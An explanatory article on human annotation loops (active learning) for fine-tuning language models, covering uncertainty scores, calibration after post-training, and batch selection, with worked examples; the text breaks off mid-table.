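# Human annotation loops for fine-tuning language models: sending the most uncertain cases to annotators

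## What an annotation loop is and what it needs

An annotation loop is a method of training a machine learning model in which the model's uncertainty helps determine which examples people label. The model processes a large set of unlabelled cases, people label the few for which its predictions are least certain, the model trains on those labels, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the general method active learning. They use it because text is nearly free to collect, but labelling it takes time and often expertise, and training can require thousands of labels.

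Google's advertising group has used such a loop to train language models that spot policy-breaking ads. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, use clickbait as their example. A general-purpose language model first sorts a very large number of ads into clickbait and benign, using a prompt that defines clickbait and no human labels. It misses a lot of clickbait at this stage, and fewer than 1% of real ads are clickbait. Software then groups similar ads within each category. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign group, the model has probably labelled very similar ads differently, which suggests it can't reliably tell which are clickbait. From each overlap, the software picks pairs of close neighbours with opposite labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs for the experts to label, it prioritises those that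 cover a wider range of ads.

The experts' labels are then split at random into two sets, one to fine-tune the model and the other to measure how well it agrees with the experts. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. The retrained model is run on the ads again, and a new round begins. The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when its agreement stops rising. In Google's tests, agreement stopped rising first, after six rounds and roughly 650 expert-labelled examples on an easier task, and after five rounds and roughly 400 examples on a harder one.

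The ads in this story are the *pool*, the stock of unlabelled cases from which the loop selects. The experts' limited time is the *label budget*, which can be measured in labels or money. The procedure that finds confusable pairs is the *selection rule*, often called an "acquisition function" in the literature. When the rule simply takes the cases the model is least sure about, it is called *uncertainty sampling*. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same setup in symbols, with a pool U, a labelled set L and a budget of k labels. Each round labels some cases from U, moves them to L and retrains the model on L. The aim is to get the best model possible with k labels.

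Testing whether the selection helped requires a *random baseline*, in which the same number of labels goes to cases drawn at random. Google's comparison instead set a few hundred expert labels against about 100,000 crowdsourced ones, so the selection, the number of labels and the skill of the annotators all changed at once. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, ran a cleaner test on OpenAI's content moderation classifier. They ran the whole procedure twice, starting each time with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, a selection rule picked about 2,000 of them, and the model trained again once those were labelled.

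One run picked cases for annotation at random. The other used a mixture of random cases, cases the model scored as probably undesirable, and cases with scores nearest 0.5, where a yes-or-no classifier is least sure. About 40% of the cases in the mixture contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% in the random run. This comparison doesn't isolate how much the uncertain cases contributed.

A loop also needs a first model good enough to give useful uncertainty estimates. Such a model is hard to train when the cases of interest are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and public datasets contained little useful data on it. To get started, they used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to write examples from hand-made templates, then labelled them.

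### What annotators supply and how a model trains on it

Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a great deal of text. The work it requires of annotators varies a lot. The quickest task is choosing a class label from a fixed list, such as clickbait or benign. Writing an answer takes longer because the annotator has to compose the reply the model should have given. To give a preference, the annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which suits tasks where people recognise quality more easily than they produce it. For a reasoning problem, the annotator can supply the correct final answer or an error report that identifies the step where a worked solution goes wrong.

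*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on class labels and written answers. Each example pairs an input with the desired output, and training adjusts the model to make that output more probable. Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) describe the usual material as carefully curated pairs of prompts and responses in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*. For class labels, developers can have the model write the label as a word, or they can replace its final layer with small output networks, one per category, as Markov and colleagues did. A written correction based on an error report can be used in the same way.

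Training on preferences requires a different method, because knowing that answer A is better than answer B does not reveal what the ideal answer would have been. Developers first train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They train it on preference pairs until it tends to give the preferred answers higher numbers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a reliable reward model is hard to train, and a poor one can badly damage the model that learns from it.

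*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places DPO at the head of a family of methods that train directly on preference data.

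*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that suits problems with a checkable answer. The model produces a group of answers to one question, each answer gets a reward, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Earlier methods instead compared each answer with the prediction of a second network, the critic, which is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

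GRPO trains a model using each answer's advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the mean reward for the group of answers to the same problem, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the method to mathematics and uses a rule-based checker to set the reward by comparing each answer with a known correct one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets two out of eight right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. One correct answer from an annotator is therefore enough to score many attempts by the model, but those scores are useful for training only when the attempts earn different rewards.

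### Why uncertain cases might teach more

The standard argument comes from a toy problem in which every case lies on a line from 0 to 1. Cases above a single cut-off are positive, and those below it are negative. The task is to locate the cut-off to within 0.001.

If any case can be chosen for labelling, the obvious way to find the cut-off is bisection. The annotator first labels the case at 0.5. If it is positive, the cut-off lies below it, and the next case to label is at 0.25; if it is negative, the next is at 0.75. Each label halves the stretch that could contain the cut-off, so ten labels narrow it to 1/1,024 of the line. Randomly chosen labels locate the cut-off only to within the gap between the highest negative case and the lowest positive one. With n labels that gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the same precision takes on the order of 1,000 labels. *Active Learning Literature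 Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the general result that getting the error rate below ε takes a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε) with bisection and to 1/ε with random labelling, so the advantage of bisection grows with the precision required. Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that bisection needs about 20 labels where random labelling would need a million.

Once the uncertain stretch is down to a hundredth of the line, 99 in 100 random labels fall outside it and only confirm what earlier labels had settled. The learner is least sure about the case at the midpoint of the stretch, and either label for that case halves the stretch. Uncertainty sampling is an attempt to save labels in the same way on real data.

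The attempt carries over several assumptions:

- The annotator is always right.
- There is only one boundary to find.
- The model can represent that boundary exactly.
- The pool is large enough to hold a case near every midpoint.

Real tasks break these assumptions, usually more than one at a time. To start with, annotators make mistakes. One wrong answer at 0.5 throws away the half of the line that contains the cut-off, and every later question then goes to the wrong half. Hino's review *Active Learning* (2020) reports that bisection works badly with even a little noise in the labels. No rule for choosing questions achieves the full saving in general. If annotators call a borderline case positive 51% of the time, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 labels to establish that the rate is 51% and not 49%, because the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the rate's distance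 from 50%.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound of this form as proof that exponential savings are not possible in general. It also identifies kinds of noise that easily mislead uncertainty-based learners. In theory, exponential savings become possible again if the classifier may abstain on cases it cannot decide.

Bisection needs a single boundary just as much as it needs correct labels. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta considers a line on which the positives occupy one short interval that could be anywhere. If the interval holds a thousandth of the cases, there are about a thousand places to look, and a negative label rules out only one of them. A 50% chance of finding the interval therefore takes around 500 labels, whatever the selection rule. Bisection helps only after the first positive case is found, when it can locate the interval's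 two ends. Finding examples of a rare category of harmful content looks like a similar problem.

When the model cannot represent the true pattern, a loop can go permanently wrong. Dasgupta's *Two faces* gives an example with four clusters of cases on a line, with 45% of the data in each of the two end clusters and 5% in each of the two between them. No single cut-off gets every case right. A small random sample at the start is likely to come entirely from the large clusters, and the first estimate of the cut-off then falls in one of the small clusters. Every later query goes to that cluster. The other small cluster never gets a label because the model confidently misclassifies it. The loop settles at an error rate of 5% when a different cut-off would have given 2.5%, and further labels do not help. Including some random cases in each round, as Markov and colleagues did, offers some protection.

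### Choosing cases before anyone has labelled them

Much of the work on "data selection" for language models addresses a different problem, which is how to discard poor or redundant answers from an existing dataset before training. This saves computing time but no annotation work, because every example is already labeled.

Arabelly and colleagues insist on the distinction between filtering labelled data and choosing data to label, and it affected their own experiments. They wanted to compare against a filtering method that picks a varied set of examples and accounts for the quality of each known answer. Because they had no answers, they had to substitute the model's confidence for the quality score. Many filtering methods cannot work as designed without labels, so their successes are weak evidence about annotation loops.

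Most experiments on label-efficient learning also begin with a fully labelled dataset, which blurs the distinction. The researchers hide the answers and reveal one only when the selection rule picks its case. Arabelly and colleagues did this with FLAN V2 and Dolly, two public collections of instructions with responses. The dataset then acts as a *simulated annotator*. This tests a selection rule fairly so long as the rule has no access to the hidden answers, but it doesn't capture how a person might get tired or be confused by a hard case. Their method selects cases just once, before any training. Using a single batch avoids retraining a large model every round, but it means the early labels can't guide which cases to label next.

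### From committees of classifiers to language models

The idea predates current language models. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed a scheme they called query by committee. It draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels so far, and requests a label only where the two disagree. Later analysis showed that the number of labels requested grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases examined, assuming that the data are noise-free, that a perfect classifier exists, and that classifiers can be drawn at random from all those that fit.

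Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used a single classifier's estimate of its own certainty to choose which texts to label, and named the method uncertainty sampling. They tested it on 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten subject categories, the most common of which covered about one headline in 200. Random sampling is nearly useless for categories this rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no positive examples. Each run started with three positive headlines, followed by 249 rounds of labeling the four headlines the classifier was least sure about. In most cases, fewer than 1,000 labels chosen this way did as well as 100,000 or more random ones, and in some, random sampling needed up to 500 times as many labels.

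That figure has two caveats. During the experiment, the program looked up each label in the agency's own keywords instead of asking a person. And in six of the ten categories, 999 selected headlines gave a better classifier than the entire training set, which should not happen if the training method makes good use of data. A method that makes poor use of large samples makes small ones look better than they are. Lewis and Gale suspected that the problem was their way of choosing which words to count.

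In 2009 Settles wrote what he believed was the first large survey of active learning. It fixed much of the vocabulary, including the pool-based cycle and the comparison with random sampling. In one of its examples, a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about baseball from those about hockey reaches 81% accuracy with 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling, against 73% with 30 chosen at random. Settles thought the published results were mostly favourable but warned that publication bias might explain some of that, and he cited studies in which active selection needed more labels than random sampling. He also noted that the labelled set reflects the model used to select it and may be less useful for training the next model.

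Language models are now used in every part of the loop, as Xia and colleagues document in their survey. Some systems prompt a language model to rank unlabelled cases by how useful their labels would be, instead of using a numerical uncertainty score. Others have the model write new cases, so the loop is not limited to the existing pool. A language model can also supply the labels, either alone or with people as backup. In one system, the model labels every case and explains its labels, a separate verifier rates them, and people redo some of those rated poorly. The label budget then has to be set in money, because the cost of a model's label depends on how much text the model reads and writes, and a person's label is priced separately.

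Despite the saving, using a language model to label text that a language model also wrote can strengthen the model's existing tendencies with each round and inflate its measured performance. If the loop contains only models, there may be no one to notice either problem.

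## Scoring how uncertain the model is about each case

At the start of each round, the model processes the pool, and each case gets an uncertainty score, which the selection rule uses to rank the cases. Scoring is simplest for a classifier because it already outputs a probability for each class. Xia and colleagues list three standard ways to turn those probabilities into one score. In the formulas, p₁ is the probability of the most likely class and p₂ is the probability of the second most likely.

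- *Least confidence* is 1 − p₁. It is high when even the model's best guess is weak.
- *Margin* is p₁ − p₂. A small margin means that two classes are nearly tied, so the selection rule takes the cases with the smallest margins.
- *Entropy* is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, added up over all the classes and measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely.

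With two classes, these scores always rank cases identically, because each depends only on how far the probabilities are from 0.5. With three or more classes they can disagree. Suppose a classifier sorts ads into clickbait, scam and benign, and gives these probabilities for two of them:

| Ad | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
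| B | 0.45, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.54 bits |

Margin selects ad A for labelling, while least confidence and entropy select ad B. For ad A, the model gives one class a probability near zero and the other two nearly equal probabilities, so a small change would flip its answer. For ad B, one class is clearly the most likely, but the others are still plausible. Margin tends to suit a loop meant to reduce wrong classifications, and entropy suits one that needs good probabilities for every class.

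### Scores for written answers

A model that writes its answers gives no ready-made list of probabilities for whole answers. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, adapt the classifier scores to this setting. The model writes an answer by taking the likeliest token at each step, and the software computes one of four scores from the probabilities along the way:

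- *Sequence probability* is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The lower it is, the less certain the model.
- *Mean token entropy* is the entropy over the vocabulary at each step, averaged over the answer.
- *Mean margin* is the gap between the two likeliest tokens at each step, averaged over the answer.
- *Minimum margin* is the smallest such gap anywhere in the answer.

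Averaging the margin over all the tokens in an answer can hide doubt about one important word. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model is unsure only about the year of a treaty. The margin is 0.02 on the year and 0.98 on the other 19 tokens, so the mean is 0.93. An answer with a margin of 0.90 on every token would rank as less certain, even though none of its words is in doubt. Minimum margin, which Bhatt and colleagues introduced, uses the lowest margin in each answer and so ranks the treaty answer as less certain.

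Sequence probability has a different flaw, a bias against long answers. If every token has probability 0.95, a 10-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and a 100-token answer has 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The long answer looks a hundred times less certain, even though each of its tokens is just as probable. A loop that used this score would tend to send annotators the cases with the longest answers, which also take the longest to write or check.

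The bias can distort how a label budget is divided among tasks. Arabelly and colleagues average the sequence probability over each task, without correcting for length, and assign labels in inverse proportion to that average. Under that rule, a task with the 100-token answers above would get about 100 times as many labels as one with the 10-token answers, until it ran out of cases.

The usual correction is to average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. Converted back to a probability, the result is 0.95 for both answers. *Perplexity* is the reciprocal of this figure, so a higher perplexity means more uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) says that the correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also err in the other direction, making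 long answers look too certain. One token at 0.3 among otherwise certain tokens gives 0.89 in a 10-token answer and 0.99 in a 100-token answer.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence. One way around this is to have the model answer the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and measure how well the answers agree. For short answers, such as numbers, software can count matches. If seven out of ten answers are 42, the agreement is 0.7. Researchers call this score *self-consistency*.

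Longer answers need sorting by meaning first. Farquhar and colleagues' *semantic entropy* does this in three steps:

1. The model writes ten answers to the question.
2. A language model checks whether pairs of answers imply each other in the context of the question. Answers that do so go into the same group.
3. The software computes −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the combined probability of the answers in group c.

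If the token probabilities are hidden, the share of answers in each group can be used as an estimate of P(c), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. Suppose ten answers are all worded differently, but seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a meaning of its own. The semantic entropy is 1.16 bits, and it would be 0 if all ten shared one meaning. An entropy computed on the exact wording would be 3.32 bits in both cases.

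The standard test of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with reference answers from existing datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning.

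Semantic entropy depends on grouping answers sensibly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave a full date and others only the year. The software put the two kinds of answer in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain although its answers were compatible. A more serious limit is that semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times. In an annotation loop, such a case never reaches an annotator, like the misclassified cluster in Dasgupta's example.

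Repeated sampling is especially useful for models that reason at length before they answer. The reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer tokens can have probabilities close to 1 even when another attempt might lead to a different answer. Comparing whole attempts, including the reasoning, would reveal this uncertainty.

### Confidence stated in words

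A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. The model can output a number from 0 to 100, or software can estimate its confidence from hedges such as "probably" and "I think". In a related method called P(True), the developer shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. To score hedges, they trained a small model on crowdworkers' ratings of hedged sentences. The best method varied from model to model. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.82 when the prompt told it to hedge where it was unsure, and 0.49 when it stated its confidence as a number. GPT-5 did better with numbers, at 0.72, than with hedges,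 at 0.53. With a plain prompt that didn't mention hedging, most models' wording hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A developer would therefore need to test the prompt on some labelled cases from their own pool before relying on it.

Stated confidence also tends to be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions one possible reason, that models imitate how people express certainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. That is a reason to be cautious about any method in which a model checks its own work.

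### Separating missing knowledge from real ambiguity

The scores described so far treat all 50–50 predictions the same, whatever the reason for them. A classifier might give an ad a 0.5 probability of being clickbait because it has seen too few ads of that kind. Researchers call this uncertainty *epistemic*, and more labels would remove it. Or the ad might be a borderline case on which experts would split evenly. That uncertainty is *aleatoric*, and it would remain however many labels the model was trained on. The loop should send annotators the cases with the most epistemic uncertainty, but a single probability can't show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

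An *ensemble* can help distinguish borderline cases from unfamiliar ones. It consists of several versions of the model that all fit the existing labels but differ in other respects, for instance because they started from different random values. Suppose an ensemble has two members. For a borderline ad, both give a 0.5 probability of clickbait. For an unfamiliar ad, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both ads, so least confidence, margin and entropy scores calculated from that average are the same for both. But only a label for the unfamiliar ad would show which member is probably right.

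Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a score. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, about which the ensemble represents some remaining doubt, and let y be the label the annotator will give. The most useful case is the one whose label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about θ the most:

score = H(θ) − H(θ | y)

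Here H is entropy, and H(θ | y) is the uncertainty about θ that remains once the label is known, averaged over the labels possible under the ensemble's predictions. Computing this directly would require updating the model once for each possible label of each case. With 100,000 cases and two labels, that is 200,000 updates per selection.

There is a shortcut, because the joint uncertainty about θ and y can be split up in two ways. It equals the uncertainty about θ plus what is left about y once θ is known, and it also equals the uncertainty about y plus what is left about θ once y is known:

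H(θ) + H(y | θ) = H(y) + H(θ | y)

Moving terms across gives:

H(θ) − H(θ | y) = H(y) − H(y | θ)

The left side is the score, which can be computed from the right side without retraining. H(y) is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, and H(y | θ) is the average of the members' separate entropies. The difference is the *mutual information* between the label and the parameters. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

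For each ad, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. On the borderline ad, each member's prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. On the unfamiliar ad, the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 each have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the score is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The original definition gives the same result. Before the label arrives, the two members are equally credible, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. If the annotator labels the unfamiliar ad as clickbait, Bayes' rule raises the credibility of the member that predicted 0.9 to 90% and lowers the other's to 10%. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a drop of 0.53. A label for the borderline ad leaves both members as credible as before.

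The formula splits total uncertainty into an aleatoric part (the average entropy of the members) and an epistemic part (their disagreement). Houlsby and colleagues point out that methods using total uncertainty alone can keep choosing cases near the decision boundary or in noisy regions, where the model learns little from labels. They also adapted BALD to preference pairs by treating "which of these two is better?" as a yes-or-no classification.

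BALD depends on the ensemble's members making different predictions on the cases they could get wrong. If every member assigns the same wrong probabilities to a case, its score is 0.

### Many small heads on one frozen backbone

An ensemble of ten large language models takes ten times the training, memory and computing time of one. A less demanding alternative keeps a single copy of the model, the *backbone*, and freezes its weights. The backbone processes each case once and outputs a list of numbers, called features, that represents it. Many small output networks, or *heads*, each make a prediction from those features, and the BALD score is calculated from their disagreement. If the backbone outputs 4,096 features, a simple head for three classes has about 12,000 weights. A hundred such heads have about 1.2 million weights, compared with billions in the backbone.

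An *epistemic neural network* generalises this design. In addition to the case x, the network takes a random input z, called the epistemic index, and variation in the output as z changes represents uncertainty that more data could remove. An ordinary ensemble fits this description if z is the number of the member to use. A more compact version, the *epinet*, is a small network that sits on top of an ordinary one:

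output(x, z) = base network(x) + epinet(features of x, z)

One part of the epinet has fixed random weights, and the rest is trained on the labels. The trainable part learns to cancel the random variation near labelled cases, so different values of z give similar predictions there. It hasn't been trained to do this far from labelled cases, so the predictions spread out. The method blocks gradients from passing back into the base network's features, so training the epinet doesn't change them.

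*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compares the epinet with large ensembles and finds that it matches them with orders of magnitude less computation. The paper uses an example to show why average predictions are not enough. In a set of gambling machines, all but one pay out at random half the time. The remaining machine either always pays or never does, with equal odds. The average prediction is 0.5 for every machine, so it can't show which one is worth testing. Predicting the results of two plays together identifies that machine, because it will pay both times or neither time. Playing it once reveals whether it always or never pays, just as one label helps most when the members of an ensemble disagree.

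The experiments used small networks, with two layers of 50 units in the main test problem, so they do not show how well the method works on a language model. Also, if a frozen backbone gives two different kinds of ad the same features, none of the heads on it can tell them apart, and their agreement will make the model look certain about a distinction it cannot make.

### How well the scores predict a model's errors

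Tao and colleagues directly compared scores that take little compute with scores that take more, using two large open-weight models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. The correct answers came from three existing sets of factual questions. The table gives the AUROC of each score, with refusals to answer counted as zero confidence. Semantic uncertainty is a type of semantic entropy score.

| Score | gpt-oss: SimpleQA | gpt-oss: NQ-Open | gpt-oss: PopQA | Qwen3: SimpleQA | Qwen3: NQ-Open | Qwen3: PopQA |
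|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Semantic uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Stated number | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hedging, when told to hedge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Perplexity needs only one answer per question, yet it beat semantic uncertainty in five of the six columns, though sometimes narrowly. In contrast, grouping answers by meaning had a clear advantage in Farquhar and colleagues' earlier tests. P(True) was close to useless for gpt-oss.

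The ranking of the scores that need little compute also varies between papers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.80 on Llama-3.1-8B, ahead of mean token entropy at 0.78 and perplexity at 0.75. One set of results in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has the opposite order, with perplexity at 0.71, token entropy at 0.69 and sequence probability at 0.68. Correcting for length therefore doesn't always help, possibly because longer answers are sometimes more likely to be wrong, so the correction removes useful information.

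*Why Don't You Know?* also tested the scores with some ambiguous questions included. All 16 scores became worse at predicting errors, and the best, semantic density, fell from 0.87 to 0.83. They became worse because they mix aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. An ambiguous question can produce varied answers from a model that isn't missing any knowledge.

On some tasks, uncertainty scores are higher on average for the model's correct answers than for its errors. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) tested language models that recommend items to users. In one setting with a Qwen model, uncertainty measured by self-consistency averaged 0.27 on correct recommendations and 0.18 on errors. Selecting the most uncertain cases there would send annotators fewer errors than selecting at random. Labelling a few hundred cases drawn at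 random from the pool is enough to detect a reversal this large.

Even when an uncertainty score finds cases the model gets wrong, labeling them may improve the model little if they are outliers or repeat others in the batch. In Bhatt and colleagues' experiments, most uncertainty scores brought no consistent gain over random selection.

### What post-training does to confidence

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers measure this with the *expected calibration error*, where 0 is perfect. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

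Calibration can get worse while AUROC stays the same. If training raised every confidence of 0.6 to 0.9 and every confidence of 0.7 to 0.95, calibration would suffer, but the ranking of cases, and so the AUROC, wouldn't change. A loop that labels only the top of the ranking would still pick the same cases. The change would matter for a loop that labels everything below a fixed confidence threshold or compares average confidence across tasks. Both kinds of loop work less well when wrong answers gain confidence faster than right ones, because this damages the ranking too.

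*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated over the meanings of their sampled answers. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, tends to make their calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* attributes this partly to incentives, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Reward models can add to the problem. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, they often favour confident answers whether or not the answers are correct.

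The most detailed measurements come from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from existing datasets. It counted the wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied these confident errors by 10 to 35. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. Confident correct answers also increased, but by a smaller factor. About 3% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 26% after post-training. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

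The multiples are approximate because the paper's tables give different counts for the same models. Part of the rise came from the chat format of the prompts. When Huang and colleagues gave only the question, without the chat format, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with public checkpoints, the number of confident errors rose at each stage of training, from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length doesn't explain the trend. Length does distort the same comparison for a Mistral model. Its answers became wordier after supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the average probability and made confident errors seem to disappear.

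Repeated sampling doesn't fully solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. The 0.51 comes from their discussion of confident errors and may not hold for questions in general, since Tao and colleagues measured between 0.67 and 0.82 on post-trained models over whole question sets.

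Supervised fine-tuning on the task itself seems to produce better-calibrated scores than reinforcement learning or DPO. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), it gave an average AUROC of 0.88 and a calibration error of 0.03, whereas reinforcement learning left an error of 0.14 and DPO showed a similar pattern. Supervised fine-tuning also restored good calibration to Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia questions, the fine-tuning data consisted of the model's own correct answers. Uncertainty scores may therefore improve in a loop that retrains on labels for one well-defined task, but they may get worse with each round in a loop that trains with DPO or GRPO.

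Developers can also change the training to keep the scores reliable. DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, however wide the gap already is. Huang and colleagues capped the gap and set the cap lower where the model was initially less certain. This cut confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2% after one pass. It would therefore make little difference to a loop that trains briefly in each round.

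Lakshmi Narayanan, Machireddy and Krishnan (2025), in *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration*, designed an extra training term specifically for annotation loops. It penalises low entropy on cases the model gets wrong and high entropy on cases it gets right. The term uses labels the loop has already collected, so it needs no separate calibration set. They tested it on image classification, using labels from existing datasets.

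### What each score costs

The model has to score the whole pool again in every round, so small differences per case add up.

| Score | Work for each case | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence, margin or entropy over classes | One pass over the input | Class probabilities |
| Sequence probability, perplexity, token entropy or token margins | One written answer | Token probabilities |
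| Stated number or hedging | One written answer, plus a few words | Text only |
| P(True) | Usually several answers, then one check | Token probabilities |
| Self-consistency | About ten written answers | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | About ten written answers and 18 to 90 checks of meaning | Text only, if it counts answers |
| Full ensemble | One pass for each member, and separate training for each | Model weights |
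| Small heads on a frozen backbone | One pass, plus a small calculation for each head | The backbone's features |

The number of checks needed to compute semantic entropy depends on how much the answers vary in meaning. Software compares each new answer with one example from every existing group, checking in both directions. Ten answers with the same meaning take 18 checks, and ten with different meanings take 90.

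Even one pass over the pool takes a noticeable amount of time. Bhatt and colleagues needed 12 hours to extract features from their roughly 99,000 prompts. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 45,000 of them and evaluating it took about 15 GPU-hours. Selection rules that compare cases with one another can take much longer. In Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' tests, one such rule, BADGE, took 24 to 107 times as long as ranking by entropy.

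Computing semantic entropy for all 500,000 samples in each round of Markov and colleagues' moderation loop would require 5 million written answers, at ten per sample. A developer could instead rank all the samples with a score that takes little compute, then generate repeated answers for only the 10,000 most uncertain, which requires 100,000 answers. But confident errors would rank as certain and never make the shortlist, so the shortlist would also need some randomly chosen cases.

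## Choosing a batch of cases from the scores

The obvious way to fill a batch of k cases is to take the k highest-scoring cases from the pool, which researchers call top-k selection. This often fails because the highest-scoring cases can be near-copies of one another or questions the model can't learn to answer. It also leaves the model's confident mistakes in the pool, because they get low scores.

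### Near-copies fill the batch

A score estimates what one label would add to what the model has learned so far. The loop doesn't retrain the model until annotators finish the whole batch, so labelling one case can't lower the scores of others like it. *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a study of materials modelling, notes that larger batches make this worse because the rule picks more cases between updates.

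Suppose annotators have time to label three of these seven ads:

| Ad | Group | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors hate this weight-loss trick | Weight loss | 0.49 |
| Doctors hate this one weight-loss trick | Weight loss | 0.48 |
| Doctors HATE this weight-loss trick! | Weight loss | 0.47 |
| You won't believe how this actor looks now | Celebrities | 0.41 |
| See this actor's new film on Friday | Celebrities | 0.12 |
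| What your bank doesn't want you to know | Finance | 0.36 |
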